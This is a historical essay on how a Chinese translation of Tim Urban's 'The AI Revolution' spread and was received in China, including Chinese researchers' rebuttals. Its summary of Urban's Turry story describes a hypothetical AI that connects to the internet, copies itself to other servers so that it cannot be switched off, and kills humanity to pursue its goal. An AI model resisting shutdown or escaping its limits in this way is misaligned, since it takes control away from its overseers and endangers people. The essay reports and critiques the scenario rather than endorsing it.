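# How Xie Xiongmaojun's Chinese translation of "The AI Revolution" spread and was received, 2015–2016

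## Tim Urban's essay and its Chinese translation, January and February 2015

"The AI Revolution" is a two-part essay about artificial intelligence (AI) that the American blogger Tim Urban published in January 2015. Urban argues that machines far more intelligent than people may well arrive this century, and that they would probably bring humanity either extinction or something close to immortality. Within weeks, a user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, writing as Xie Xiongmaojun (谢熊猫君), had translated the essay into Chinese, and by February readers were sharing the translation on the messaging app WeChat. Chinese AI researchers discussed its claims later that year, and again around March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

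Urban and his childhood friend Andrew Finn founded the blog Wait But Why in 2013. Urban writes very long posts for it that explain a subject from scratch in slangy prose, and illustrates them with rough stick figures. Y Combinator (2018), a start-up investor that interviewed him on its podcast, said his posts on AI, Elon Musk and the Fermi paradox had been read millions of times. Urban published *The AI Revolution* (2015) in two parts, "The Road to Superintelligence" on 22 January and "Our Immortality or Extinction" later that month. In *The AI revolution link*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the day Part 2 came out, Ryan reported 22,000 social media shares for Part 1 and predicted that the essay would be the standard popular introduction to AI risk for some years. In June, Guan (2015) recommended the essay to lay readers in *Wait But Why*, published on the site of the Future of Life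 Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

### From 1750 to the intelligence explosion

Urban begins Part 1, which Gizmodo republished, by imagining that a time machine brings a man from 1750 to 2015, where the shock might kill him. If that man went home and brought someone forward from 1500, the visitor would be impressed but would live. To find someone who would die of shock in 1750, he would have to go back to about 12,000 BC, before the first cities. A hunter-gatherer from that time would in turn have to go back more than 100,000 years, to people without fire or language. By this measure, the same amount of progress once took 100,000 years, later took about 12,000, and most recently took a couple of centuries.

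Urban takes his explanation from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist then working at Google, whose "law of accelerating returns" holds that technology advances exponentially because each advance speeds the next. Kurzweil estimated that progress in 2000 was five times faster than the twentieth century's average, fast enough to repeat the whole century's progress in 20 years. He thought another century's worth had happened by 2014, expected another by 2021, and predicted that the twenty-first century would bring a thousand times the progress of the twentieth. Urban thinks people resist such figures because they extrapolate in straight lines, and because progress comes in S-shaped waves (slow, fast, then level), so a flat stretch like 2008 to 2015 is a poor guide to the long-term pace.

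He then sorts AI into three levels. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam, and was already widely used in 2015. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could do any intellectual task that a person can. Urban borrows his definition of superintelligence from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes it as an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including social skills and wisdom.

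Getting from narrow AI to AGI takes computing power and a way to make the machine clever. Urban again follows Kurzweil on computing power. Kurzweil took experts' estimates for single regions of the brain, scaled them up by weight, and repeatedly got around 10^16 calculations per second for the whole brain. China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer already ran at more than three times that rate. A thousand dollars bought about a thousandth of the brain's estimated rate in 2015, up from a trillionth in 1985, and on that trend would buy all of it by 2025. Urban admits that nobody knew how to make a machine clever, but he lists three possible approaches, which are copying the brain, imitating evolution, and building a program whose main job is to do AI research and rewrite itself.

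Self-improvement also drives the step Urban cares about most, from AGI to superintelligence. If a program as intelligent as a dim human has the goal of raising its own intelligence, each success makes it better at the task, so the next improvement is easier and larger. The statistician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In Urban's illustration, AI takes decades to reach the level of a four-year-old. Within an hour of reaching that level, it unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, and 90 minutes later it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human.

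### The staircase and the survey

Part 2, on Wait But Why, opens with a drawing of a staircase with animals on its steps, humans above chimpanzees. Urban says in a footnote that he did not use data to place the animals. He writes that a chimp can become familiar with both people and skyscrapers but can never grasp that people built the skyscrapers. Running its brain thousands of times faster would not help, because the gap is in quality rather than speed. A machine two steps above us would be as far beyond us as we are beyond the chimp, and an intelligence explosion would carry it much higher. Urban therefore concludes that nobody can know what a superintelligence would do. He still makes many predictions about it, and the essay is consistent only if he means that we cannot know its methods but can know its motives.

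For dates, Urban used a 2013 survey in which Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent C. Müller asked hundreds of AI experts when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. Urban reported that the median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, and put the chance of superintelligence following within two years at 10% and within thirty years at 75%. Urban guessed that this chance would reach 50% at about twenty years, so he added twenty to 2040 and got 2060 as a ballpark date for superintelligence. No expert in the survey gave that date, and the sum of two medians is not generally the median of the sum.

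He backs it with a poll that the author James Barrat took at an annual AGI conference, where 42% of respondents expected AGI by 2030, another 25% by 2050, and only 2% never. People who attend a conference on AGI are not a neutral sample. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, on average, gave a 52% chance to a good or extremely good outcome, 31% to a bad or extremely bad one, and 17% to a neutral one.

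### Turry, and the two ways off the beam

Urban explains the danger with a story. Robotica, a start-up with 15 employees, builds Turry, a robot arm that writes "We love our customers" on cards. Its one goal is to write and test as many notes as it can and to keep getting better at it. Turry gets better at writing, then at improving itself, and one day asks for samples of casual English. The engineers break a company rule and connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later, tiny machines built to Turry's plan release a poison gas that kills everyone on Earth, and Turry starts turning the planet into paper, pens and copies of itself.

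Urban insists that nothing in the story turns evil, and Turry's goal stays the same throughout. He takes from Bostrom the claim that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal", meaning that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a machine does not abandon a silly goal as it becomes more intelligent. Turry's other behaviour comes from planning how to achieve its goal. It cannot write notes if people switch it off, so it needs to survive, and making notes takes matter and energy, both of which human bodies contain. Unplugging the machine fails because a superintelligence would have foreseen it, and Turry had already copied itself to other servers during its hour online. A kinder goal would not obviously help, because a system told to make people happy might find that electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres work best.

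Urban wavers because of the other possible outcome. Bostrom calls extinction an "attractor state", one that species fall into and never leave, and thinks there may be a second, in which a species becomes permanently safe from extinction. Urban pictures life as walking along a balance beam between the two. Nearly all species so far have fallen off on the side of extinction, and he thinks superintelligence would probably knock humanity off one side or the other. He takes his picture of the good side mostly from Kurzweil, who expected AGI by 2029 and the singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee, by 2045. Tiny robots in the blood would then repair ageing cells, and people would gradually replace their bodies with parts that do not wear out. Near the end, Urban admits that he wants the world to take as long as it needs over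 safety, but feels differently when he remembers that he might die just before death can be cured.

### What rests on Kurzweil and what on Bostrom

Urban took his predictions of rapid progress and a utopian future from Kurzweil, and most of his warnings about danger from Bostrom. The distinction matters because the essay's Chinese critics, among them the AI researcher William Wang, mainly criticized Kurzweil.

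If the law of accelerating returns were a bad guide to the future, the dates of 2029 and 2045 would lose their support, and the essay would lose much of its urgency. The argument about Turry would still hold, because it concerns what a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal would do, whenever someone builds one. According to Urban's account on Wait But Why, Bostrom thinks nobody has grounds for confidence about when superintelligence will arrive, and allows anything from ten years to the end of the century.

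Urban calls the intelligence explosion the ultimate example of Kurzweil's law, but the reasoning behind it is Good's. That reasoning concerns a single program rewriting itself, which could happen even if the wider history of technology followed no curve. The objection that does apply to it comes from Kurzweil's doubters, who argue in Urban's account that each further gain in intelligence may be so much harder than the last that the acceleration cancels out. Urban reports the exchange without settling it.

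### Muehlhauser's corrections

On 20 May, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) gave the essay its most useful early check in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, which goes through both parts passage by passage. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make superintelligent machines safe, and said he agreed with Urban in general.

Several of Muehlhauser's corrections weaken the case that all this is near. He wrote that accelerating progress may hold for information technology, but that economists and others dispute it for fields such as energy and transport. He added that most of the essay does not depend on the answer. Urban had combined several surveys, some of people who mostly were not AI scientists. The most-cited living AI researchers gave a median of 2050 for AGI, ten years later than Urban's figure. Urban had also written that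 scientists had just emulated the 302-neuron brain of a flatworm, and had extrapolated from there to ants and mice. Muehlhauser answered, "No we haven't." He also noted that Kurzweil himself had assigned the 86% success rate behind his reputation as a forecaster. Independent graders scored Kurzweil much lower, though Muehlhauser still guessed that the record was fairly impressive.

Muehlhauser was more sympathetic on the intelligence explosion but just as exact. A very fast jump from AGI to superintelligence was a minority view among the experts in Urban's own survey. Muehlhauser expected human engineers to do most of the work up to AGI, with self-improvement taking over only around that point, and he knew of almost nobody working directly on self-improvement in 2015. He also doubted the 90-minute ascent, because much learning requires waiting for slow events in the world, which a faster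 processor can't speed up. He remarked that computers could not yet reliably beat people at Go "but they will soon", ten months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

Muehlhauser thought Urban had been too gentle about safety. Many people in the essay's worried camp were 65 to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction, a much more pessimistic view than the nervous uncertainty Urban described. Muehlhauser also rejected the hope that developers could get a system working first and fix its goals afterwards. He compared this to giving a security expert three years to make Microsoft Windows unhackable. The expert would have to start from a different system, he argued, because nobody designed Windows to be unhackable. In 2017 he added a note saying that his view on fixing goals afterwards is contentious.

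Little of this bears on the story of Turry, except the reminder that most AI programs at the time did not pursue goals. As far as he could tell, Siri mostly followed a long list of rules.

### The translation on Zhihu

Xie Xiongmaojun (*xiongmao* means "panda") posted the translation twice on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, once as an answer to a question and once as an article in a personal column. Zhihu's readers upvote the answers they like, and authors can also run their own columns. The site opened in January 2011. At first it courted experts and admitted people mainly by invitation, but by May 2015 it had about 17 million registered users.

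The credit line survives in a reader's post on a Chinese forum from 2016, after AlphaGo's victory. It lists Xie Xiongmaojun as the author and Zhihu as the source. Commercial reprints require the author's permission, while others need only state the source. The post also links to the column and to both parts of Urban's original. Without those links, a reader could easily take the essay for Xie Xiongmaojun's own, because the credit line has no place for a translator.

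The term "strong AI" has two meanings that need to be kept apart in the Chinese debate. Urban mentions that AGI is sometimes called "strong AI", and he means only that the machine can do what people can do. In philosophy, the term refers to the thesis that a computer with the right program would really have a mind. John Searle gave the thesis that name in 1980 and argued against it with a thought experiment, the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering notes in Chinese. His replies convince the people outside, but he understands none of them. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position.

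The Chinese term, 强人工智能, is a literal translation of "strong AI" and carries both senses. A Chinese writer who calls 强人工智能 impossible may therefore mean that machines will never match the range of human abilities, or that they will never be conscious. Only the first claim contradicts Urban. He mentions Searle in a sidebar on consciousness in Part 2, then sets the question aside because Turry could cover the Earth in paper without being conscious.

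## How the translation travelled, February 2015 to March 2016

The earliest dated account of the essay's spread in China comes from a critic, William Wang (王威廉, 2015), then a doctoral student in AI at Carnegie Mellon University. In *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"), he wrote in June that a Chinese translation had appeared in February, soon after the original, and had spread widely on WeChat. He gave no figures, but said the article had astonished readers, especially ordinary people, and left many asking whether AI would soon leave humanity with nothing to do but wait for death. Wang was rebutting the essay, so he had some reason to exaggerate its effect, though he had less room to exaggerate its spread because his Chinese readers used WeChat themselves.

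Wang does not name the translator. Xie Xiongmaojun is the most likely candidate, because his version was on Zhihu at about the right time and at least one reader remembered it a year later. But two people could easily have translated a popular English essay in the same month, and Wang's description would fit any faithful translation. His article is good evidence that a Chinese translation of the essay circulated on WeChat, but weaker evidence that it was Xie Xiongmaojun's.

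### The title on WeChat

On WeChat the essay was retitled 《人工智能达到奇点——最强论证文三部曲》, roughly "AI reaches the singularity: the strongest argument, in three parts". Urban had called his two parts "The Road to Superintelligence" and "Our Immortality or Extinction". Wang does not say who changed the title, but it may have been the owner of a public account, a WeChat channel that publishes articles for subscribers, who pass them on to friends and groups. Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, put the number of these accounts at around 8.5 million. That figure is from some years after 2015, but it suggests why an owner competing for readers might want an attention-grabbing title.

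Someone scrolling past the new title could take its forecast as news that AI had already reached that point, because Chinese verbs carry no tense and nothing in the title places 达到 ("reach") in the future. Urban's rough estimate for superintelligence was 2060. "Strongest argument" is also an odd description of an explainer that sets out the views of several camps of experts and ends with Urban undecided about how fast he wants the technology to come.

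The word "singularity" probably did more to shape how people read the essay. Neither of Urban's titles used it. In China, as elsewhere, the word was closely tied to Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had a Chinese edition with a cover line about computers surpassing human intelligence in 2045. A reader who found the essay under its WeChat title would have expected Kurzweil's thesis. That title doesn't refer to Bostrom's warning about machines with carelessly chosen goals, which takes up much of Part 2.

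The "three parts" are puzzling because the original had two, as Guan noted when recommending it. Someone may have split the text into instalments or added another article. Length alone did not require a split, since Mao and Shi-Kupfer mention WeChat articles as long as an academic paper.

Wang quotes what he calls the essay's conclusion, that the birth of a superintelligence would be like an all-powerful god descending to earth, and that we would then care only about whether the god was kind. In Urban's original, this thought ends Part 1 and leads into Part 2. Wang also gives only the title of Part 1. Either he was judging the essay by its first half, or the copy he saw ended there. Anyone who read only that far saw the historical curves and the intelligence explosion but not the story of Turry, which is in Part 2.

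### A reader who came back

The translation still had readers a year later. The forum post that preserves Xie Xiongmaojun's credit line is by someone who had read the essay a year before and read it again after AlphaGo won. The poster wrote 看一次吓死一次, "every time I read it, it scares me to death". The win is presumably the one over Lee Sedol, who resigned the first game on 9 March 2016, as Zhu Shiqi (朱诗琦, 2016) reported for the news site ifeng. That would put the poster's first reading around March 2015, which fits the month Wang gives.

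By Urban's definitions, a program that plays Go is narrow AI, so the match did not confirm his forecast. But it let people watch a machine outplay a human, and this reader went back to a text about where that might lead.

Other people felt the same fear without any sign of having read Urban. *奇点降临* (2016) ("The singularity arrives"), an article in a Chinese science journal, describes its author's nameless fear after Lee's defeat. It also says that people had been feverishly hyping the singularity for several years, so Urban's essay was at most one part of that hype.

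The forum post also includes a list, in English, of more than thirty works from Urban's reading. Several are by sceptics, among them Paul Allen's "The Singularity Isn't Near", Theodore Modis's "The Singularity Myth" and Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Still Can't Do*. A reader of this copy with good English could therefore look up the case against Kurzweil. Wang complained that the essay's hand-drawn charts had no sources. That could mean that the WeChat copy was missing the list, or only that the charts themselves lacked references.

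### What readers argued

One frightened forum user and Wang's astonished public are little evidence of what Chinese readers thought of the essay's reasoning. The nearest evidence is Mao and Shi-Kupfer's study of the wider debate on the same two platforms, WeChat and Zhihu. They searched for posts on "AI ethics" and "AI morality" up to the end of 2020, and analysed 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts. They did not study Urban's essay, but their material begins in November 2014, a few weeks before he published it.

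They found that fears of AI surpassing humanity were especially common on Zhihu before 2018. Over the whole period, 38.7% of Zhihu posts focused on AI's risks, 19.4% were positive, and most of the rest were neutral. On WeChat, where nearly half the writers were researchers in AI ethics and governance, 27.1% stressed the risks and only 7.1% thought AI generally beneficial. Zhihu therefore had a larger share of optimists as well as of people focused on risk, so it was not simply the more fearful platform.

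The worried Zhihu users wrote about AI turning "hostile" or "evil", or about a strong AI with consciousness that would manipulate people. Turry, the AI in Urban's essay, is dangerous without being malicious or conscious, so people could share Urban's fear of AI without having understood his argument.

Many other users thought that humans could steer the technology. Those who knew the field often based this view on the difference between narrow AI and strong or superintelligent AI. Someone could accept Urban's three levels and still reply that all the machines of the time were at the first level, narrow AI.

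Others were calm for a different reason. One Zhihu user wrote in 2014 that there was no point in fearing what was coming anyway. The user argued that human bodies are too fragile for civilisation to last 100,000 years or cross light years, so it would most likely have to move from carbon to silicon. This is close to the hopeful future that Urban took from Kurzweil, and it appeared on Zhihu before Urban published his essay. People on the site were therefore already having this argument when the translation arrived.

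Mao and Shi-Kupfer also found that Zhihu users seldom cited foreign sources and more often referred to science fiction, such as *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*. A user who had learned the argument from Xie Xiongmaojun might well have credited a Chinese name, or nobody, so this finding is weak evidence that few people had read Urban in translation, or that science fiction did more than essays to spread the fear.

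Around the time of the 2015 World Robot Conference, Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gave figures similar to Urban's. He said the step from narrow to strong AI might take decades, but some people expected the next step, to superintelligence, to take two years, and the longest forecast was 30. He thought the film *Lucy*, whose heroine's mental powers grow without limit, illustrated that second step well.

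The survey Urban used had the same intervals, two years and thirty years, but the experts attached odds to each. Jiang's version gives no odds and makes thirty years the outer limit. He may have got the numbers from the translation, from Bostrom or from another source.

One reader of the English original described a change of mind in an online comment. They had thought superintelligence unlikely, though probably fatal if it came. After reading Urban, they thought it quite likely, and found even the happy endings an awful way to organise society. The Chinese forum post records only fright, and people can be frightened by a possibility they still think is remote.

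### Views, shares and belief

There is no confirmed count of views, shares or upvotes for the Chinese translation. A forum user reported 22,000 social media shares for Part 1 of the English original and guessed that this meant hundreds of thousands of views. That ratio of shares to views cannot be applied to WeChat, where people pass articles around in private groups.

Even an exact count, if large, would show only that the translation held many people's attention, not whether they accepted 2045 or 2060 as a date. A view may be a glance, and the Chinese reader who read the essay twice would have added two views to the total. People share things because they agree, are alarmed, or want to ask a friend if it can be true. An upvote on Zhihu may be thanks for translating a very long essay. Mao and Shi-Kupfer note that Zhihu ranks answers by how many replies or likes they have drawn, so more people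 see a popular answer, which brings it more upvotes.

Such figures do exist for more recent essays. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. He found more than 20 articles each on "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and "AI 2027", a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. He found 13 on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and six on "Superintelligence Strategy", which is about how states might deter one another from building superintelligence.

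Most of the 61 sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimated that "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay probably had over a million readers, and that the other two probably had hundreds of thousands. On Zhihu, discussions of Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views, and discussions of "AI 2027" had nearly 200,000.

Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essays' claims. He calls the general pattern serious and sympathetic engagement, but his percentage does not establish sympathy, because a writer who summarises an essay without comment may agree with it or may only want traffic. The figure also covers only the people who wrote the articles, not the far larger number who read them.

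The early response to "AI 2027" shows that a large view count can include readers with very different reactions. In April 2025 one Zhihu thread about it had 155,480 views, 238 followers and about 36 answers. Some users dismissed the scenario as half science fiction. Another took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well, and many objected to its portrayal of China as the villain. A search of the main platforms found only one full Chinese translation, by Google's Gemini model, and it had 105 views. People seem to have read the English original or relied on summaries, whereas "The AI Revolution" spread in 2015 through a full translation.

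Duff also found that only 43% of his sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. The financial news provider Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Another translation, from a headhunting firm, replaced the party with "large state entities". Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves, since the originals were freely available in China and some sources discussed the subject openly.

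Urban's essay contained much less for a Chinese editor to remove, because it mentions China mainly as the owner of a very fast supercomputer. The only recorded change is the WeChat title, which made the essay sound more dramatic, whereas the later editors mostly toned things down.

Nobody made a count like Duff's while the translation was new, and it would be hard to make one now. Mao and Shi-Kupfer describe WeChat's data interface as notoriously difficult to access. They had to find old articles through Sogou, an outside search engine, and could not tell how its ranking affected their results. On Zhihu, they collected three answers to each question, but the site did not show when the question was first asked.

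Their sample covers February 2015, but an essay about the singularity might not come up in a search for "AI ethics". They also removed duplicates before their analysis. That makes sense in a study of opinions, but a measure of the translation's reach would have to count the copies made as one account after another reposted the text.

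## An AI researcher's rebuttal, June 2015

Wang published his rebuttal as a column in the magazine of the China Computer Federation, a professional society for computer scientists. He researched machine learning, language and speech, and thought that someone from the field ought to correct what ordinary readers had picked up on WeChat. In the full title, he asks whether singularity theory is a scientific theory about AI or junk science. He introduces Urban as a politics graduate with a promotional blog who padded Kurzweil's theory with scientific fantasies and sensational terms such as "time travel". Urban's time machine was only a thought experiment about the pace of change. Wang then asks whether the theory is science, who Kurzweil is and what he wants, and whether the AI of 2015 was reason to worry.

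### The test for a scientific theory

Wang traces the singularity to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Wang says Kurzweil turned this science fiction material into a doctrine in 2005, gave it the date 2045, and attached commercial ventures to it, such as Singularity University. Wang's reference list shows that Vinge made the prediction in a NASA publication. Wang doesn't mention I. J. Good, whose argument about self-improving machines Urban had used.

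Wang tests singularity theory against the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of a scientific theory as a well-supported explanation of some part of the natural world that combines facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. He says that singularity theory offers no mathematical statement or proof, no actual technology, no measure for checking it and no repeatable experiment. He adds that mainstream AI researchers never accepted the theory, and that the theory produced nothing useful in the ten years after Kurzweil's book.

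Wang is right that it fails the Academy's definition. Kurzweil noticed a pattern in history and extended it, which is much less than a well-supported explanation. Wang is also right about the charts. Urban's hand-drawn curves of human progress look like measurements, but no unit of progress covers both farming and smartphones.

But Wang added some requirements of his own, since the Academy's definition mentions neither mathematics nor proof. He took the definition from a booklet in which the Academy defended evolution against creationism, and Darwin set out that theory with hardly an equation. Kurzweil also gave critics plenty to check, because he named years. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* quotes him telling a conference in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010, shrunk into people's clothing, with images written directly to the retina. That didn't happen. Vinge's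 30 years were up in 2023, and the human era had not ended. Wang's case would have been stronger if he had assessed these predictions one by one.

I think the more serious problem is that Urban's readers wanted to know whether the singularity was going to happen, not whether it was a scientific theory.

A forecast can deserve attention without being a theory in the Academy's sense. Defence ministries plan for wars that no theory predicts, and would be negligent not to. The physicist Michael Nielsen asked a more useful question in the title of a 2011 post, *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, because people can answer it with odds. "No need to worry" is also a forecast, and Wang had no equation or experiment to support it either.

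### Kurzweil's credentials and his pills

Wang searched the paper library of the AAAI, an international association for AI research, and found nothing by Kurzweil or about singularity theory. In DBLP, a German database of computer science publications, he found a few items from the previous 20 years, which he dismissed as abstracts without technical content or chatter without data. His case is strongest on the history of speech recognition, his own subject. He traced it from Bell Labs through Raj Reddy's doctoral work at Stanford to the statistical systems that Fred Jelinek built at IBM and the Bakers built at Carnegie Mellon. Kurzweil does not appear in this history, so Wang rejected the claim that Kurzweil invented the technology.

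Some of Kurzweil's publicity makes a narrower claim. A profile on the website of the management writer Tom Peters, *Kurzweil, Ray*, credits him with the first large-vocabulary speech recognition sold commercially. It also credits him with the first software to read print in any font and the first machine to read print aloud to blind people. Wang says he has no space to discuss the reading machine, the scanner or the print-reading software and leaves readers to look into them, though they are the stronger part of Kurzweil's case as an inventor. He also presents "ultimate thinking machine" as Kurzweil's description of himself, but the profile attributes the phrase to *Forbes*.

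Wang's argument about Kurzweil's motive is stronger. He cites a passage in *The Singularity Is Near* where Kurzweil says he takes 250 pills a day and weekly infusions to live long enough for the singularity. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. He also sold longevity products under the name Ray & Terry's. Because he hoped to live until the singularity and sold supplements to people with the same hope, he had good reason to expect it early. This is grounds for distrusting his date, though it doesn't establish the right one.

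Wang then lists eight ways Kurzweil supposedly sells junk science, and credits them to a detailed analysis by the American broadcaster CBS. His source, CBS News' *How Ray Kurzweil Sells His Junk Science*, is a post by Geoffrey James on a sales-advice blog. James compares Kurzweil with John Brinkley, who became a multimillionaire in the 1930s by implanting goat glands in men to restore their virility. He draws nine rules from the two careers and recommends them to people who sell real products.

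In Wang's version, Kurzweil plays on fear and popular culture, cites famous people instead of evidence, argues from authority and makes up evidence. Wang also says that Kurzweil treats real science as junk, has his family vouch for him and uses gullible reporters. Wang left out James's rule about having several products to sell, though it would have suited his point about the pills.

Wang also made some of James's charges harsher. James wrote that Kurzweil's critics are immediately given a list of his degrees and awards. Wang wrote that Kurzweil faked awards, though Kurzweil did receive the US National Medal of Technology. James complained that a *New York Times* article ended with a testimonial from Kurzweil's son. Wang seems to have misread "testimonial", because he wrote that Kurzweil used his son in testimony (证词). On fear, James mentioned only Kurzweil's promise that people could escape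 death by moving their brains into a computer. Wang added that Kurzweil preaches that AI will destroy humanity, which is much closer to Bostrom's concern than to Kurzweil's.

James was on Wang's side, but the two differed on AI's recent progress. James wrote that AI software had seen no significant breakthrough in decades, while Wang credits deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, with real progress.

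Even if all of Wang's charges were accurate, they would only tell readers how far to trust Kurzweil. Wang never mentions Bostrom, whose argument about goals is behind the essay's warning, or the survey from which Urban took his dates. That survey gave readers a reason to expect human-level machines by the middle of the century without relying on Kurzweil. Bostrom's argument was also getting academic attention. Two months after Wang's article, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in the journal *Futures*. Academic attention does not make an argument right, but a critic who judged ideas by their academic standing had some reason to answer Bostrom's.

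### "No need to worry at all"

Wang's third question is whether the current development of AI should make people fear for their safety. He answers that there is "no need to worry at all" (完全没必要担心). He says many of the systems in use fell short of expectations, including Amazon's new home assistant, Alexa. Speech recognition got a great many words wrong when the speaker was old, very young or had a strong regional accent. Machine translation had some success between Spanish and English but did worse from Chinese or Arabic. Wang includes a picture of machine translation in daily life in which the English text is an error message from the translation server. He expected similar failures over the next ten years, rather than robots cleverer than people.

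He credits deep learning with gains in recognising speech and classifying images and text, and attributes those gains to more data and larger models. But he sees no breakthrough in reasoning, logic, planning or robotics, which he regards as the core of AI. He quotes Eduard Hovy, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, who asked what use another 1% of accuracy was when no program could explain what "bought" means in "Xiaoming bought a car".

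Wang's description of AI in 2015 is sound, and it would have helped a reader who thought the end was close. But Urban would have agreed with most of it. Everything on Wang's list is narrow AI in Urban's scheme, and neither Urban nor Kurzweil had set Wang's ten-year deadline.

The weakness of AI in 2015 was good evidence about how it would perform in 2016, but much poorer evidence about 2040. To judge the longer term, a critic needs to know how fast the technology is improving, or what would stop it. Science and Technology Daily (2015), a Chinese newspaper, reported in July that Google had raised the accuracy of its speech recognition from 84% in 2012 to 98% in 2014. On those figures, its error rate fell to an eighth in two years. An average can hide high error rates for children or people with accents, so Wang's complaint may also have been accurate, but he looked only at a single year's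 failures and ignored the trend.

He doesn't name anything that would stop it, either. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2015) was just as impatient with the hype, writing that a system that learns to detect a cat from 10 million video frames is a long way from understanding what a cat is. Yet he saw no limit in principle, because "carbon isn't magical". Wang's article would have been more careful if he had also separated the question of whether machines are close to thinking from the question of whether they ever could.

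He ends with a joke from Justine Cassell, an expert on conversational agents, that there was no need to fear robots because their batteries would be flat in 20 minutes. Urban had already answered this in his story about Turry, an AI that had copies of itself on other servers.

### Language and reasoning in late 2026

Wang's judgement on reasoning no longer holds. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and gave them, without hints, to AI agents, which are language models equipped with tools. Most of the problems would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the answers right with web search, at an average cost of under $3 a problem, and 92% without it.

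One of the problems concerns black strings, which are extended relatives of black holes. The expected solution is to find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and write a program that solves them without going wrong at the end points. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. The question is so terse that a solver needs to know the field well just to understand it. In mathematics, as Chandra and colleagues note, AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

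The physics problems were "turn-the-crank" exercises that extend known results with known techniques. Agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, and human experts still had to decide which questions were worth asking. The graders also checked only final answers. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics that cover the steps as well. The five models it tested fully solved between 49% and 68% of the problems that asked for a derivation of a published result. With tools, four of the five completed more of the problems that changed the theoretical conditions, but they still made conceptual errors and left out arguments. The two tests used different problems, so their scores are not directly comparable, but Wang's doubts about understanding are still partly justified.

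Gemini's Chinese translation of "AI 2027" was the same kind of job Xie Xiongmaojun had done ten years earlier. Physics problems don't test how well machines now understand children or people with strong accents. They also don't resolve Hovy's question, which is close to Searle's, about what "bought" means to a computer.

This shows that the failures of 2015 were a poor guide to the following decade. It doesn't confirm Urban's forecast, since no machine has made anything like the 90-minute ascent he imagined.

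### Western reassurance and Huang Tiejun's "super brain"

On 25 March 2015, three months before Wang's article, Fortune China ran a similarly reassuring piece, whose title assures readers that robots will not turn on humanity. It was a translation of Sherman (2015), *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, an article in the American edition of *Fortune* that collects statements from five experts. Sherman was responding to warnings from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Neither version mentions Urban's essay, and nothing indicates that Fortune China ran the piece as a reply to Xie's translation.

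Of the five, only the neuroscience entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins addresses the mechanism Urban relied on. He says "There won't be an intelligence explosion," but in the quoted passage he gives little reason beyond his confidence in machines modelled on the neocortex. The economist David Autor argues that machines still struggle with tasks that need common sense and adaptability, which is close to Wang's third point. The ethicist Deborah Johnson mainly discusses who is responsible for what an autonomous drone does.

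Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, calls it unrealistic to fear computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". This does not answer Urban's story, because Turry never wakes up or turns on anyone. Littman (2015) had made a similar case in January, objecting to the alarming headlines that followed an open letter about the future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research doubts that people will lose control of AI, because he expects them to be very proactive in how they use it. Wang also cites Horvitz for starting a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford. Both the study and the expectation suggest that Horvitz thought the subject needed sustained attention, which is different from thinking there was no need to worry.

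Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), a computer scientist at Peking University, took superhuman AI seriously in the same year. His article on whether people could create a "super brain" appeared in *China Reading Weekly* on 7 January 2015, two weeks before Urban published Part 1, so it can't have been a reply to the essay or its translation. According to Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to matching or surpassing the human brain by imitating it, physically or in simulation. He pointed out that electronic devices can outperform neurons, and that machines could run without stopping, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass humans, and expected AGI around 2045.

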